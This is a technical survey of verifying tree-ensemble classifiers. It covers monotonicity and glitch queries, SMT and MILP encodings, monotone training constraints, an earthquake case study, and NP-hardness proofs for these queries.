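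Monotone scores imply monotone classes, but not the other way round. Between (1.5, 4) and (3.5, 4), the score of the two-tree model falls from 1.5 to 1, but the class stays 1. Adding a base score of 2 to every output would put all inputs in class 1, so the class would be monotone in every feature even though the scores would still fall by as much as before.

Whether to check monotonicity of the score or of the predicted class depends on whether the cut-off between the classes is fixed. If a score falls from 1.5 to 1, the class changes when the cut-off is 1.2. Monotone scores are therefore equivalent to monotone classes at every possible cut-off, and a bank that may later move its approval threshold needs monotone scores. The probability of class 1 rises with the raw score, so it is monotone exactly when the score is.

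An encoding should require the other features to be exactly equal in the two inputs, although the definition of Chandra and colleagues only requires them to be approximately equal. With any tolerance, a model fails if its class depends on another continuous feature, because one can raise the checked feature slightly while moving the other across the point where the model stops predicting class 1.

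### Earlier checks with SMT solvers

Chandra and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no tool was known for checking monotonicity in tree ensembles, and looked for violations by random sampling. But Devos and colleagues had already described the two-input query in 2020 and run it with their SMT-based method. They used an example from the XGBoost documentation, with data generated by

y = 5x₁ + sin(10πx₁) − 5x₂ − cos(10πx₂) + noise

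The outcome generally rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, with waves superimposed on these trends. An ordinary boosted model reproduces the waves, while a model trained with monotone constraints follows only the trends. Devos and colleagues used a tool that can check any property expressible as an SMT formula to prove that their models were monotone, so the 2025 statement is accurate only for tools made specifically for monotonicity. The test was easy, with two features and at most 50 trees.

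*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) also uses an SMT solver, but for models of any kind. It trains a decision tree to imitate the model, uses the solver to search the tree for violations, and retrains the tree when its predictions differ from the model's. On census data, this took an average of 19 retrainings for a random forest and 25 for gradient boosting. The method can confirm violations on the original model, but finding none does not prove that the model is monotonic, because the solver analyses only the tree.

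A violation is not always a defect, because many real relationships rise and then fall. Chandra and colleagues found non-monotone behaviour in large parts of the input space of every model they sampled and, after inspection, judged that the training data often justified it. The query is useful when there is an independent reason, such as the laws of soil mechanics, to expect a feature to affect the output in only one direction.

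### Checking one tree at a time

The query with two copies of the whole ensemble takes a lot of computation, but it is unnecessary if every tree is increasing in the feature, because Kumar proves that the ensemble is then increasing too. If two inputs differ only in that feature, each tree gives the higher input at least as large a value as the lower one, and adding up these inequalities gives the same inequality for the sums. A base score adds the same amount to both sides, so the inequality still holds.

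Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) prove a weighted version of this result in their paper on DISSOLVR, a model that predicts how well substances dissolve. It holds if no tree has a negative weight, so it covers averaging in random forests and the learning rate in boosting.

Monotonicity of a single tree can be checked without a solver by comparing pairs of leaves. Leaves never overlap, so if the boxes of two leaves overlap in every feature except j, one lies entirely below the other in j. The tree violates monotonicity in j exactly when the lower leaf of some such pair has the larger value. In tree 1 of the example, the leaf for x < 2 has value 1 and the leaf for x ≥ 2, y < 5 has value −2. These leaves overlap in y, so tree 1 is not increasing in x. Tree 1 is increasing in y and tree 2 does not test y, so the ensemble is increasing in y. When y ≥ 5, tree 1 always gives 1 and tree 2 increases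 with x, which proves the true half of the claim about x, that the ensemble is increasing in x for y ≥ 5.

The converse is false. Suppose two trees split at the same threshold on the same feature:

| | Below the threshold | At or above it |
|---|---|---|
| First tree | 1 | 0 |
| Second tree | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 |

The first tree decreases, but the second increases by more, so the ensemble is increasing. If a tree fails the check, the ensemble may therefore still be monotone, and the tree's counterexample may not apply to the ensemble. *Silas* (2019), a machine-learning tool with a built-in verifier, has the same limitation for other kinds of specification. It checks each tree separately with Z3. A specification that every tree satisfies also holds for the ensemble, but if one tree violates it, the ensemble may still satisfy it because the other trees outvote that tree.

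Even if a tree fails the check, the ensemble's largest drop cannot exceed the sum of its trees' largest drops, which is 1 + 0 = 1 here. One can also check groups of trees instead of single trees, since the proof works for any parts that add up to the whole ensemble. Checking the two trees above as one group determines whether the ensemble is monotone.

### Monotone constraints during training

Many boosting libraries can enforce monotonicity while they build the trees. In XGBoost and LightGBM, the user assigns each feature 1 for increasing, −1 for decreasing or 0 for no constraint.

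Rejecting splits that violate the required order is not enough, because later splits could undo it. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) describes how LightGBM prevented this at the time. Suppose a split on an increasing feature gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The midpoint, 0.45, becomes an upper limit for every later leaf on the left and a lower limit for every later leaf on the right, so no leaf on the left can exceed one on the right, whatever features the later splits use.

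The midpoint rule is stricter than necessary. In an example by Auguste and colleagues, the right side splits again on another feature, into leaves with values 0.5 and 0.8. Some training points on the left have a true value of 0.7, and raising the constrained feature would move them only to the 0.8 leaf. The midpoint rule caps their prediction at 0.45. A less strict rule caps it at the smallest value on the right, 0.5. The most exact rule compares only leaves that lie opposite each other, so it allows 0.7, but it takes longer to compute.

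Auguste and colleagues also penalize constrained splits near the root, where they limit the most leaves. With a penalty setting of 0.5, the algorithm counts 50% of such a split's benefit at the root, 75% one level down and 87.5% two levels down. On census data, the less strict rule and the penalty together reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% later.

All of these rules make the ensemble monotone by making each tree monotone. They therefore exclude ensembles like the pair of trees in the table above, whose sum is monotone although one tree is not. A constrained model should also always pass the tree-by-tree check, so a failure would indicate a fault in the library or in the saved model. Some libraries have their own check. According to *monotone_constraints*, H2O's check tests whether each parent's prediction lies between those of its children, but it is off by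 default.

Constraints can also make trees stop growing early. According to XGBoost's documentation, the library's faster training methods consider only a limited number of candidate thresholds, and the constraints may rule out all of them. Users can reduce this risk by allowing more candidates.

### What the constraints cannot express

Each feature has one sign, which applies to its whole range. A sign can't require the score to increase with x only when y is at least 5, or to increase with x up to some point and decrease after it. A solver query can include either condition. Sign constraints also apply only to numeric features, since categories have no natural order.

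A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of a feature's effect but not the level of the output. A model whose predicted risk falls with groundwater depth can still predict a high risk at 6 metres if the other features raise the score enough.

The guarantee can also be weaker than it sounds because it assumes that other features stay fixed. Ramani and colleagues constrain their model to predict higher solubility as the temperature T rises. Three of its features depend directly on temperature: T itself, 1/T, and T divided by the estimated melting point. The constraints on these features have consistent signs, so a real rise in temperature moves all three in the direction of higher predicted solubility. But the model for several solvents has 24 other features that describe how the two substances interact, and these are also calculated by dividing by T. The temperature constraints do not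 cover them, so warming a real mixture could still lower the prediction. For a given pair of substances, one could check this by finding the temperatures at which any feature crosses a threshold and evaluating the model once between each two neighbouring temperatures.

### The earthquake case study

Kumar tested what constraints achieve on the Christchurch earthquake data. Each of the 7,291 sites has four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face (such as a river bank), ground slope, and peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of the shaking. At 42% of the sites, the ground had spread sideways by more than 0.3 metres. The models had to satisfy four specifications:

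- **A, water table:** if groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, the model does not predict spreading.
- **B, shaking:** stronger shaking never lowers the score.
- **C, distance:** if the free face is more than 2.5 km away and the shaking is below 0.35 g, the model does not predict spreading.
- **D, flat ground:** the same as C, but only where the slope is below 0.1%.

B is the only monotonicity property and the only one that needs two inputs. Every model that satisfies C also satisfies D, and checking D shows whether a failure of C persists in the least plausible places. The thresholds are specific to Christchurch, and only four training sites meet the conditions of C.

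The study compares XGBoost models with explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up scores from lookup tables.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no constraints | fails | fails | fails | fails | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, three features constrained | fails | proved | fails | fails | 69.3% |
| EBM, no constraints | fails | fails | fails | fails | 80.1% |
| EBM, shaking constrained | fails | proved | fails | fails | 70.5% |
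| EBM, all four features constrained | fails | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

The second model had to predict lower risk for deeper groundwater and greater distance from a free face, and higher risk for stronger shaking. It still predicted spreading at a site where groundwater was 5.014 metres deep and the free face was only 11 metres away. Deeper groundwater did lower the predicted risk, but the short distance outweighed that effect.

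The EBM with four constraints failed only A, with a counterexample that had a score of 0.012, or a probability of 50.3%. An SMT solver returns any counterexample, not necessarily the worst one, so this score does not support Kumar's description of the violation as a thin margin. For the unconstrained XGBoost model, the study reports counterexamples to A with scores of 0.065, 1.405 and 2.31. If the EBM is monotone in all four features, its score in the region is highest at the corner with groundwater only just deeper than 5 metres, zero distance to the free face, the steepest slope and the strongest shaking. Evaluating the model once at that corner would give the true margin. The reported counterexample has a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g, well short of the limits of 10.5% and 0.57 g.

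Two other methods missed violations that the solver found. Kumar evaluated the unconstrained XGBoost model on a regular grid of 1.6 billion points and found no violation of C in 184 seconds, whereas the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lay in a strip about 5 metres wide in the distance feature, while neighbouring grid points were more than 16 metres apart. The study also applied SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, to a site where groundwater was at 5.65 metres and the model predicted spreading with 91% probability. SHAP ranked groundwater as the least important of the four features, so the explanation would have given an engineer little reason to suspect a problem with that feature.

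### 480 seconds or 0.6

Kumar proved B for the constrained XGBoost model in two ways. The direct query, with two copies of the ensemble, took 480 seconds. Checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds in total. The direct query contains two sums of 100 trees each, while each separate query involves one tree and no sum.

The comparison favours the shortcut because training had already made every tree monotone. In an ordinary model, some trees will usually not be monotone, and only the direct query can then determine whether the ensemble is. That query can still be fast when a violation is easy to find, and it took less than a second on the unconstrained model. It is slow when the ensemble is monotone but some of its trees are not, because the solver must then prove, without the shortcut, that no counterexample exists.

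The EBMs allow the same decomposition, with lookup tables in place of trees. In the unconstrained EBM, the table for shaking had 272 segments where the score fell. Queries about the whole sum were harder to solve for these models, and a specialised linear-arithmetic solver took 1,331 seconds to find a violation of C.

### The cost in accuracy

Together, the constraints on three features lowered the XGBoost model's accuracy by 13.2 percentage points, which overstates the loss from B alone. In the EBM, constraining only the shaking lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Kumar trained 33 models with different settings, and none was both fully compliant and more than 80% accurate. In this wider comparison, however, a model counted as compliant if its score never fell along 120 sampled profiles of increasing shaking. This test was not a proof, and it did not cover A, C or D.

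Monotonicity constraints reduce predictive performance much less on other data. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained models to predict loan defaults and bankruptcies on five datasets with three boosting libraries. The constraints lowered AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, by at most 2.9%, and by no more than 0.2% on the two largest datasets. The largest loss was on Polish company bankruptcies, where 41 of 64 features had constraints. There AUC fell by 2.4% on average, but the Brier score, which measures the error of the predicted probabilities, got 12.9% worse, which would matter to a lender who sets interest rates from those probabilities.

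These figures are not directly comparable with the earthquake results because AUC and accuracy are different measures. Still, the contrast fits Koklev's explanation that the performance lost by adding constraints depends on how well they match the data. The unconstrained earthquake models were also more accurate on sites held out from training, so at least some of their non-monotone patterns are present in the records and are not just memorised noise. One possible reason is that the four features leave out soil type. If the more strongly shaken sites had firmer soil, a model without soil data would learn that stronger shaking means less spreading, and would predict spreading in Christchurch more accurately than a model constrained to follow the physics.

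## Glitches: ordering and sign conditions on three inputs

Because violations of monotonicity are often harmless, Chandra and colleagues look for a narrower pattern, in which the output reverses direction over a small range of one feature's values. One of their examples is a boosted model that predicts breast cancer from 22 measurements of cell nuclei, including how indented the nuclei are. When the indentation measurement rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, with the other 21 features fixed, the output falls from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rises to 0.71. With a cut-off of 0.5, the predicted diagnosis changes twice.

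### Definition and magnitude

A glitch in feature i consists of three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that agree in every other feature and meet these conditions:

- The inputs are in order: x_i⁻ < x_i < x_i⁺.
- The output falls and then rises, or rises and then falls.
- Both changes in the output are large compared with the distance between the outer inputs.

The magnitude of the glitch measures the last condition:

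min( |f(x⁻) − f(x)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)| ) / (x_i⁺ − x_i⁻)

Because the formula uses the smaller of the two changes, a steep drop followed by a tiny recovery has a small magnitude.

In the two-tree example, the points (1.9, 4), (2.5, 4) and (3, 4) have scores of 1.5, −1.5 and 1. The score changes by 3 and then by 2.5 over a distance of 1.1, so the magnitude is 2.5/1.1, or about 2.27. Moving the first point to x = 1.99 raises the magnitude to about 2.48. It can approach 2.5 but never reach it, because x⁻ must be below 2 and x⁺ must be at least 3, so the model has no largest glitch. Nor does any tree ensemble that has glitches only in continuous features, because one of the two outer cells always excludes its edge nearest the other cell.

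The magnitude depends on the feature's units. Measuring a distance in kilometres instead of metres makes every magnitude in that feature a thousand times as large. Chandra and colleagues therefore rescale all real-valued features to run from 0 to 1.

It also depends on whether f is the raw score or the probability. The three scores above correspond to probabilities of 82%, 18% and 73%, which gives a limit of 0.55 instead of 2.5. Converting scores to probabilities preserves every reversal but can change which glitch is the largest. A drop in the raw score from 9 to 5 barely affects the probability, while a drop from 1 to −1 lowers it from 73% to 27%.

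### Why a glitch needs more than one jump

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its output never changes by more than L per unit of distance. Chandra and colleagues prove that any glitch in such a function has magnitude at most L/2. If the outer points are a distance d apart, the middle point is within d/2 of one of them, so the output changes by at most L × d/2 between those two points. Dividing by d gives L/2. The function L|x| reaches this bound at the points −1, 0 and 1.

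The bound does not cover tree ensembles because their output jumps at thresholds. But a glitch in an ensemble must span the whole cell that contains its middle point, so its magnitude can't exceed the range of possible scores divided by the narrowest gap between two thresholds on the same feature. In the two-tree example, the scores range from −1.5 to 4 and the gap is 1, so no glitch can have a magnitude above 5.5.

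This requirement separates glitches from violations of global robustness, which need only a single jump. An ensemble can easily have no glitches. For example, a score that is monotone in a feature never reverses along it, so a proof of monotonicity also rules out glitches in that feature. The tree-by-tree check from the previous section can prove monotonicity in a fraction of a second.

A feature can also be free of glitches without being monotone. Suppose the score rises with x when y is below 5 and falls with x otherwise. The score is then neither increasing nor decreasing in x overall, but it never reverses direction as x increases with y fixed.

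### Three search problems

Chandra and colleagues pose three problems:

- Given a feature i and a number α, find a glitch in feature i with a magnitude above α, or report that none exists.
- Given only α, do the same across all features.
- Find the glitch with the greatest magnitude in the whole model.

They prove that the first two problems are NP-complete. Narrowing the feature ranges turns any of the problems into a local search, for example around one patient's record.

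### Three copies in order

The encoding in the paper combines several predicates, which are conditions on the variables. The consistency predicate contains the 2016 encoding's rules for a single input: the ordering chain, one leaf per tree, and the constraints for each split. The program includes this predicate once for each of the three inputs, with separate variables each time. These constraints don't relate the inputs to each other, so another predicate has to order the inputs.

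If feature i is fixed in advance, the threshold variables of every other feature are equal in all three copies. Naik and colleagues impose the same equality on two copies. For each threshold k on feature i, the order inequalities from the monotonicity query become

p_k⁺ ≤ p_k ≤ p_k⁻

These inequalities still allow two of the inputs to share a cell. Summing over the thresholds on feature i, the program can rule this out with

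Σ(p_k⁻ − p_k) ≥ 1 and Σ(p_k − p_k⁺) ≥ 1

which place at least one threshold between each pair of neighbours. No glitch is lost, because two inputs in the same cell have the same score.

The third copy adds few independent threshold variables. With 30 features and 20 thresholds on each, all copies share 580 variables and feature i needs 60, for a total of 640, compared with 620 in the two-copy program. The program has three times as many leaf variables as for one input, but the leaves whose paths don't test feature i again cancel out of every difference between scores.

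If the solver has to choose the feature, the order predicate becomes a long "or" with one alternative per feature. One way to write it is to give each feature j a yes-or-no variable s_j, require these variables to sum to 1, and apply the order inequalities to every feature together with

p_{j,k}⁻ − p_{j,k}⁺ ≤ s_j

When s_j is 0, the outer inputs agree at every threshold on feature j. The middle input lies between them, so it agrees too, and only the chosen feature can vary. This encoding takes one query instead of one per feature, but which threshold variables are equal and which leaves cancel are no longer known before solving.

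### Two thresholds, not two trees

Proposition 3.1 of the paper states that every glitch in feature i involves two distinct trees, one with a threshold between x_i⁻ and x_i and the other with a threshold between x_i and x_i⁺. Both thresholds are necessary, but they can belong to the same tree. For example, a single tree that outputs 1 if x is below 2, −1 if x is from 2 up to 3, and 1 otherwise has a glitch.

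The published proof shows that a threshold must separate each pair of neighbouring inputs, but not that the thresholds come from different trees. The error affects neither the encoding, which doesn't use the proposition, nor the NP-completeness proof, which uses only the part about thresholds.

It would matter to anyone who used the proposition to save time by skipping features that only one tree tests. A safe rule is to skip features with fewer than two distinct thresholds. In the two-tree example, this rule skips y, whose only threshold is 5. It also skips every yes-or-no feature. The proposition is correct as stated if all the trees have depth 1, because each tree then has only one threshold.

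### Writing the distance with threshold variables

The magnitude depends on the distance between the outer inputs, but a program for a fixed feature doesn't need their exact values. The shortest possible distance runs from the upper edge of the interval that contains x_i⁻ to the lower edge of the one that contains x_i⁺. Both edges are linear in the threshold variables. If x ranges from 0 to 10 in the two-tree example, the distance is

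D = [2(1 − p₂⁺) + (1 − p₃⁺)] − [10 − p₂⁻ − 7p₃⁻]

The first bracket is the lower edge of one of the three intervals (0, 2 or 3), and the second is an upper edge (2, 3 or 10). When x⁻ is below 2 and x⁺ is at least 3, D is 3 − 2 = 1. The real distance is always greater than D but can be arbitrarily close to it. Therefore, some values in these cells give a magnitude above α exactly when the smaller change in the score exceeds αD.

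When the solver chooses the feature, continuous variables for the feature values are simpler. The outer copies, x⁺ and x⁻, agree on every feature except the chosen one, so summing their differences over all features gives the distance.

A count of thresholds could replace the distance. Naik and colleagues measure how close two inputs are by counting the threshold variables in which they differ. In the example, the outer inputs differ in two, the minimum for any glitch. The count doesn't depend on units, but it also doesn't reflect how wide the intervals are.

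### What the sign condition says

The last predicate in the published encoding concerns the signs of the three raw scores, which this section calls f⁻, f and f⁺. It requires both of the following:

- f⁻ and f⁺ are both at least 0, or both are below 0.
- Either f < 0 and f⁻ ≥ 0, or f ≥ 0 and f⁺ < 0.

The first line means that the outer two inputs have the same class. If that class is 1, only the first alternative in the second line can hold, so f is negative at the middle input. If it is 0, only the second can hold, so f is at least 0 there. The whole predicate can therefore be true only when the three classes are 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0.

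One yes-or-no variable z is enough to write this in linear form. Let z be the class of the outer inputs. The sign test from the MILP section then gives

- −M(1 − z) ≤ f⁻ ≤ Mz − ε(1 − z), and the same for f⁺
- −Mz ≤ f ≤ M(1 − z) − εz

Here M is at least as large as the absolute value of any score, and ε is a small positive margin. Solving a separate program for each pattern removes the need for M. For example, the pattern 1, 0, 1 requires only f⁻ ≥ 0, f ≤ −ε and f⁺ ≥ 0.

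In the two-tree example, that program has this solution:

| | p₂ | p₃ | q₅ | Example | Raw score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower input | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1.99, 4) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Middle input | 0 | 1 | 1 | (2.5, 4) | −1.5 | 0 |
| Upper input | 0 | 0 | 1 | (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |

The program for 0, 1, 0 has no solution because, for any given y, the model assigns class 0 to at most one interval of x. The first program also has no solution if q₅ is set to 0, because every input with y ≥ 5 gets class 1.

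### Glitches that the sign condition misses

A glitch requires the output to reverse direction, but the class need not change. Scores of 3, 1 and 2 form a glitch, but all three inputs have class 1, so the published encoding excludes them. Adding a base score of 2 to the two-tree model changes the scores along x to 3.5, 0.5 and 3. The magnitude still approaches 2.5, but the encoding finds no glitch for the same reason.

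Even the glitch in the NP-completeness proof fails the sign condition. The proof constructs a model whose three scores are m, 0 and m for a positive whole number m. Since a score of 0 counts as class 1, the class never changes.

Every solution of the published encoding is a glitch, but if no solution exists, that rules out only the glitches that change the class twice. As with monotone classes, this guarantee is enough only for yes-or-no decisions with a fixed cut-off.

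Encoding the full definition is actually simpler. For a dip, the program needs

f⁻ − f ≥ αD and f⁺ − f ≥ αD

and for a peak, it needs the same inequalities with the left sides reversed. The three inputs lie in different cells, so D is positive, and these two inequalities express both the reversal and its size. They contain no absolute values, and if dips and peaks have separate programs, no large constants either. A user who wants only changes of class can add the sign condition to them.

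### Finding the largest glitch

For the third search problem, Chandra and colleagues print this objective, where α is now a variable:

(smaller change in the score) − α × (distance between the outer inputs)

It multiplies two variables, so the program is no longer a MILP. Some solvers accept such products, but the solution would still not be the largest glitch.

The main text of the July 2025 paper minimises the objective, so the solver can lower the result without limit by raising α. The appendix maximises the same expression, which makes the smallest allowed α optimal. If that is 0, the distance disappears from the objective and the solver returns the glitch with the largest change in score, however far apart its outer inputs are. For example, if a model has one glitch with a change of 3 over a distance of 2 and another with a change of 2 over a distance of 0.5, the solver would return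 the first, even though its magnitude is 1.5 and the second's is 4.

The repair is to fix α, ask whether any glitch has a greater magnitude, and repeat with a better value. Each of these queries is linear. In the two-tree example, the magnitude lies between 0 and the bound of 5.5, and bisection proceeds as follows:

| α | Glitch with magnitude above α? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | no | 0 to 2.75 |
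| 1.375 | yes | 1.375 to 2.75 |
| 2.063 | yes | 2.063 to 2.75 |
| 2.406 | yes | 2.406 to 2.75 |
| 2.578 | no | 2.406 to 2.578 |

The range narrows toward 2.5. If a query times out, the glitches found so far still give a lower bound and the last "no" answer gives an upper bound.

Using the printed objective with a fixed α can take fewer steps. The solver maximises the smaller change minus α times the distance, and the magnitude of the solution becomes the next α. This is Dinkelbach's method for maximising a ratio. For the two glitches above, the solver starts with α = 0 and finds the one with magnitude 1.5. With α = 1.5, the objective is 3 − 3 = 0 for that glitch and 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 for the other, so the solver switches. With α = 4, the objective is not positive for any glitch, which proves that 4 is the largest magnitude. For an ensemble, the method always ends because there are finitely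 many combinations of cells.

### What the Vikriti tool found

Chandra and colleagues implemented their searches in a tool called Vikriti and ran it on 15 models with 4 to 1,000 trees. With α set to 0.001, they found glitches in at least one feature of every model. In a diabetes model, a bankruptcy model and a heart-failure model, every feature had a glitch. They ran the fixed-feature queries with both Gurobi and Z3, and Gurobi was much faster.

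However, these counts give little information about whether the output reverses over short distances. The features run from 0 to 1, so the distance between the outer inputs is at most 1 and the magnitude is at least as large as the smaller change in the output. Any reversal with changes above 0.001 therefore qualifies, even if it spans the feature's whole range. If Vikriti applies the sign condition as printed, the counts give the number of features in which the class can change and then change back.

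Ten of the models form five pairs, each with one model trained to be robust and one trained in the ordinary way. In three pairs, the robust model had glitches in fewer features: 1 of 8 versus 3 of 8 for breast cancer, 6 of 8 versus all 8 for diabetes, and 68 of 76 versus 98 of 99 for web spam. In a fourth pair, both models had glitches in 12 of 22 features.

The search for the largest glitch finished within 5,000 seconds on ten models. Nine of the reported magnitudes were between 0.018 and 0.154, and the tenth, for a model of defects in steel plates, was 2.66. It is unclear what these figures measure, given the problems with the objective. On the breast-cancer model with 22 features, the search timed out with a best magnitude of 0.1. But the example at the start of this section, which also involves 22 features, has changes of at least 0.418, so its magnitude on a scale from 0 to 1 must be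 at least 0.418 too. Either the search stopped far below the true maximum or the two results use different scales.

Chandra and colleagues also tested whether glitches are a better sign of faulty behaviour than robustness violations. They sampled 100 test points per feature for each of the ten paired models and searched a small neighbourhood of each point for both glitches and robustness violations. They then classified the robustness violations as anticipated, unanticipated or inconclusive, and did not regard the anticipated ones as anomalies.

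| Model | Radius | Anticipated | Unanticipated | Inconclusive | Glitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust | 0.278 | 190 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 0.067 | 104 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Diabetes, robust | 0.036 | 389 | 2 | 1 | 23 |
| Diabetes, ordinary | 0.004 | 349 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| IJCNN competition, robust | 0.004 | 35 | 137 | 86 | 34 |
| IJCNN competition, ordinary | 0.004 | 133 | 217 | 46 | 31 |
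| Web spam, robust | 0.004 | 0 | 333 | 128 | 0 |
| Web spam, ordinary | 0.004 | 10 | 96 | 19 | 72 |
| Two-class digits, robust | 0.004 | 784 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-class digits, ordinary | 0.004 | 2,341 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that counting robustness violations would grossly overstate the number of anomalies. Overall, 80% of the violations were anticipated, but most of these came from the digit models. In all four IJCNN and web-spam models, unanticipated violations outnumbered anticipated ones.

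Glitches were much rarer than robustness violations (177 against 5,440), partly because of how the two are defined. If a glitch changes the class, at least one of its three points has a different class from the test point at the centre of the neighbourhood, so the neighbourhood also contains a robustness violation.

The number of glitches does not rise consistently with the number of unanticipated violations either. The robust web-spam model had 333 unanticipated violations and no glitches, while the robust diabetes model had 2 unanticipated violations and 23 glitches. Chandra and colleagues did not sort the glitches as they had sorted the violations, so the experiment doesn't show what share of the glitches were faults.

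The random sampling for monotonicity violations mentioned in the previous section used 10,000 points for each of the same ten models. The share of points with non-monotone behaviour ranged from 0.6% for the ordinary digit model to 35% for the ordinary diabetes model.

### The breast-cancer glitch in detail

The appendix lists all 22 feature values of the breast-cancer example. In the original units, the outer inputs are 0.0032 apart and the smaller change in the output is 0.418, which gives a magnitude of about 130. But the input can't belong to a real patient, because its standard error for the radius of the nuclei is −0.6, and a standard error is never negative.

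The value −0.6 may be harmless, because it is the same in all three inputs and any other value from the same interval would give the same outputs. If the model's lowest threshold on this feature is positive, as expected after training on positive values, replacing −0.6 with a small positive number preserves the glitch.

Another inconsistency may be harder to repair. The dataset's "worst" columns average the three largest values in each image, so the worst area can't be smaller than the mean area. But in the example, the worst area is 653.59 and the mean area is 698.8. The model's thresholds determine whether other values from the same intervals satisfy the rule. If none do, no real patient could have a record in these cells.

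Nothing stops a solver from returning such inputs. Varshney and colleagues note that their definition of sensitivity depends only on the trained model, so counterexamples can lie arbitrarily far from real data. The same is true of glitches. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they have not yet tested this. Both rules that the example violates are linear, so a MILP or SMT search can include them as constraints and return only glitches that satisfy them.

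## Which queries are NP-hard and which are easy

For a single decision tree, a short program can answer every query in the previous sections without a solver. For a sum of trees, most of these queries are NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer every instance of them in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the model's size). They are hard because the same input must reach the leaves chosen in all the trees.

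### One tree in linear time

Chen and colleagues check the local robustness of one tree by computing the box of inputs that reach each leaf. The root's box is the whole input space, and each split cuts its node's box in two along one feature. For the given input to reach a leaf, each feature that lies outside the leaf's box has to move to the box's nearest edge. The largest of these moves is the L∞ distance to the leaf, and r* is the smallest distance to any leaf of another class.

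Storing a separate box for every leaf takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Chen and colleagues make the time proportional to the number of nodes alone by updating a single distance on the way down the tree. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to other distances, such as L0, L1 and L2.

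Queries about two or three inputs take longer but still run in polynomial time. We can check sensitivity by comparing pairs of leaves, as in the tree-by-tree monotonicity check, and a tree with n leaves has fewer than n² pairs. For glitches, we compare triples of leaves, and there are fewer than n³ of those.

### Why a sum of trees is harder

For an ensemble, adding up each tree's most extreme reachable leaf value gives only a bound, because there may be no single input that reaches all of these leaves. If each feature of (2.5, 4) may change by up to 0.6, the upper bound for the two-tree model is 4, but its highest score in that region is 1.5.

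In an ensemble of many trees, choosing a leaf that looks good in one tree can rule out good leaves in dozens of others. Logic puzzles have the same structure, and the hardness proofs rely on this similarity.

### Turning clauses into trees

The usual way to prove that a problem is hard is to translate a known hard problem into it. Kantchelian and colleagues start from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

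The translation from 3-SAT turns each clause into a tree and each variable into a feature. The tree for "a or not b or c" tests a, then b, then c, and only one path makes the clause false (a false, b true, c false). The leaf on that path has value −m, where m is the number of clauses, and the other leaves have value 1. If an input satisfies every clause, the score is m. If at least one clause fails, the score is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. The model therefore has an input with a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for finding such inputs would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

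A small radius does not make the problem easier in the worst case. All the thresholds in this construction are 0.5, so arbitrarily small changes to an input whose features all equal 0.5 can produce every assignment.

The problem is also in NP, meaning that one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, because running the model on an input gives its score. Sensitivity and glitch queries are in NP for the same reason. Problems that are both in NP and NP-hard are called NP-complete. Running the model can quickly confirm a counterexample, but nobody knows a general way to write a polynomial-length proof that a large ensemble has none.

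Kantchelian and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether single-feature sensitivity is hard, because in that problem the two inputs may differ only in the chosen feature. Ahmad and colleagues add to the formula a variable v and a clause that is true only when v is true. If v is false, the tree for this clause outputs a penalty that forces class 0. If v is true, the class is 1 exactly when all the original clauses hold. Changing v alone can therefore change the class exactly when the original formula has a solution. This proves that single-feature sensitivity is NP-complete even if no tree is deeper than 3. Adding features that never affect the output extends the result to any fixed number of sensitive features.

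The proof needs trees of depth 3 because each clause has three variables. Ahmad and colleagues could not extend it to depth 2 because satisfiability with two variables per clause (2-SAT) can be solved in polynomial time.

### A proof for trees of depth 1

Varshney and colleagues closed the gap by starting from a different problem, subset sum. Given a list of whole numbers and a target k, the problem is to decide whether some of the numbers add up to k.

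Take the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 9. Each number becomes a tree with a single split on its own yes-or-no feature, which outputs the number if the feature is 1 and 0 otherwise. A fourth tree splits on another feature, s, and outputs −9.5 if s is 0 and −8.5 if s is 1. The first three features select a subset, and the score is the subset's sum plus the output of the fourth tree:

| Selected numbers | Sum | Score if s = 0 | Score if s = 1 |
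|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −9.5 | −8.5 |
| 3 | 3 | −6.5 | −5.5 |
| 5 | 5 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| 6 | 6 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | 9 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | 11 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3, 5 and 6 | 14 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Changing s raises the score by only 1, so the class changes only if the sum lies between 8.5 and 9.5. Since the sum is a whole number, it must be 9. With a target of 10, the fourth tree would output −10.5 or −9.5. No subset adds up to 10, so the ensemble would not be sensitive to s. In general, the ensemble is sensitive to s exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution.

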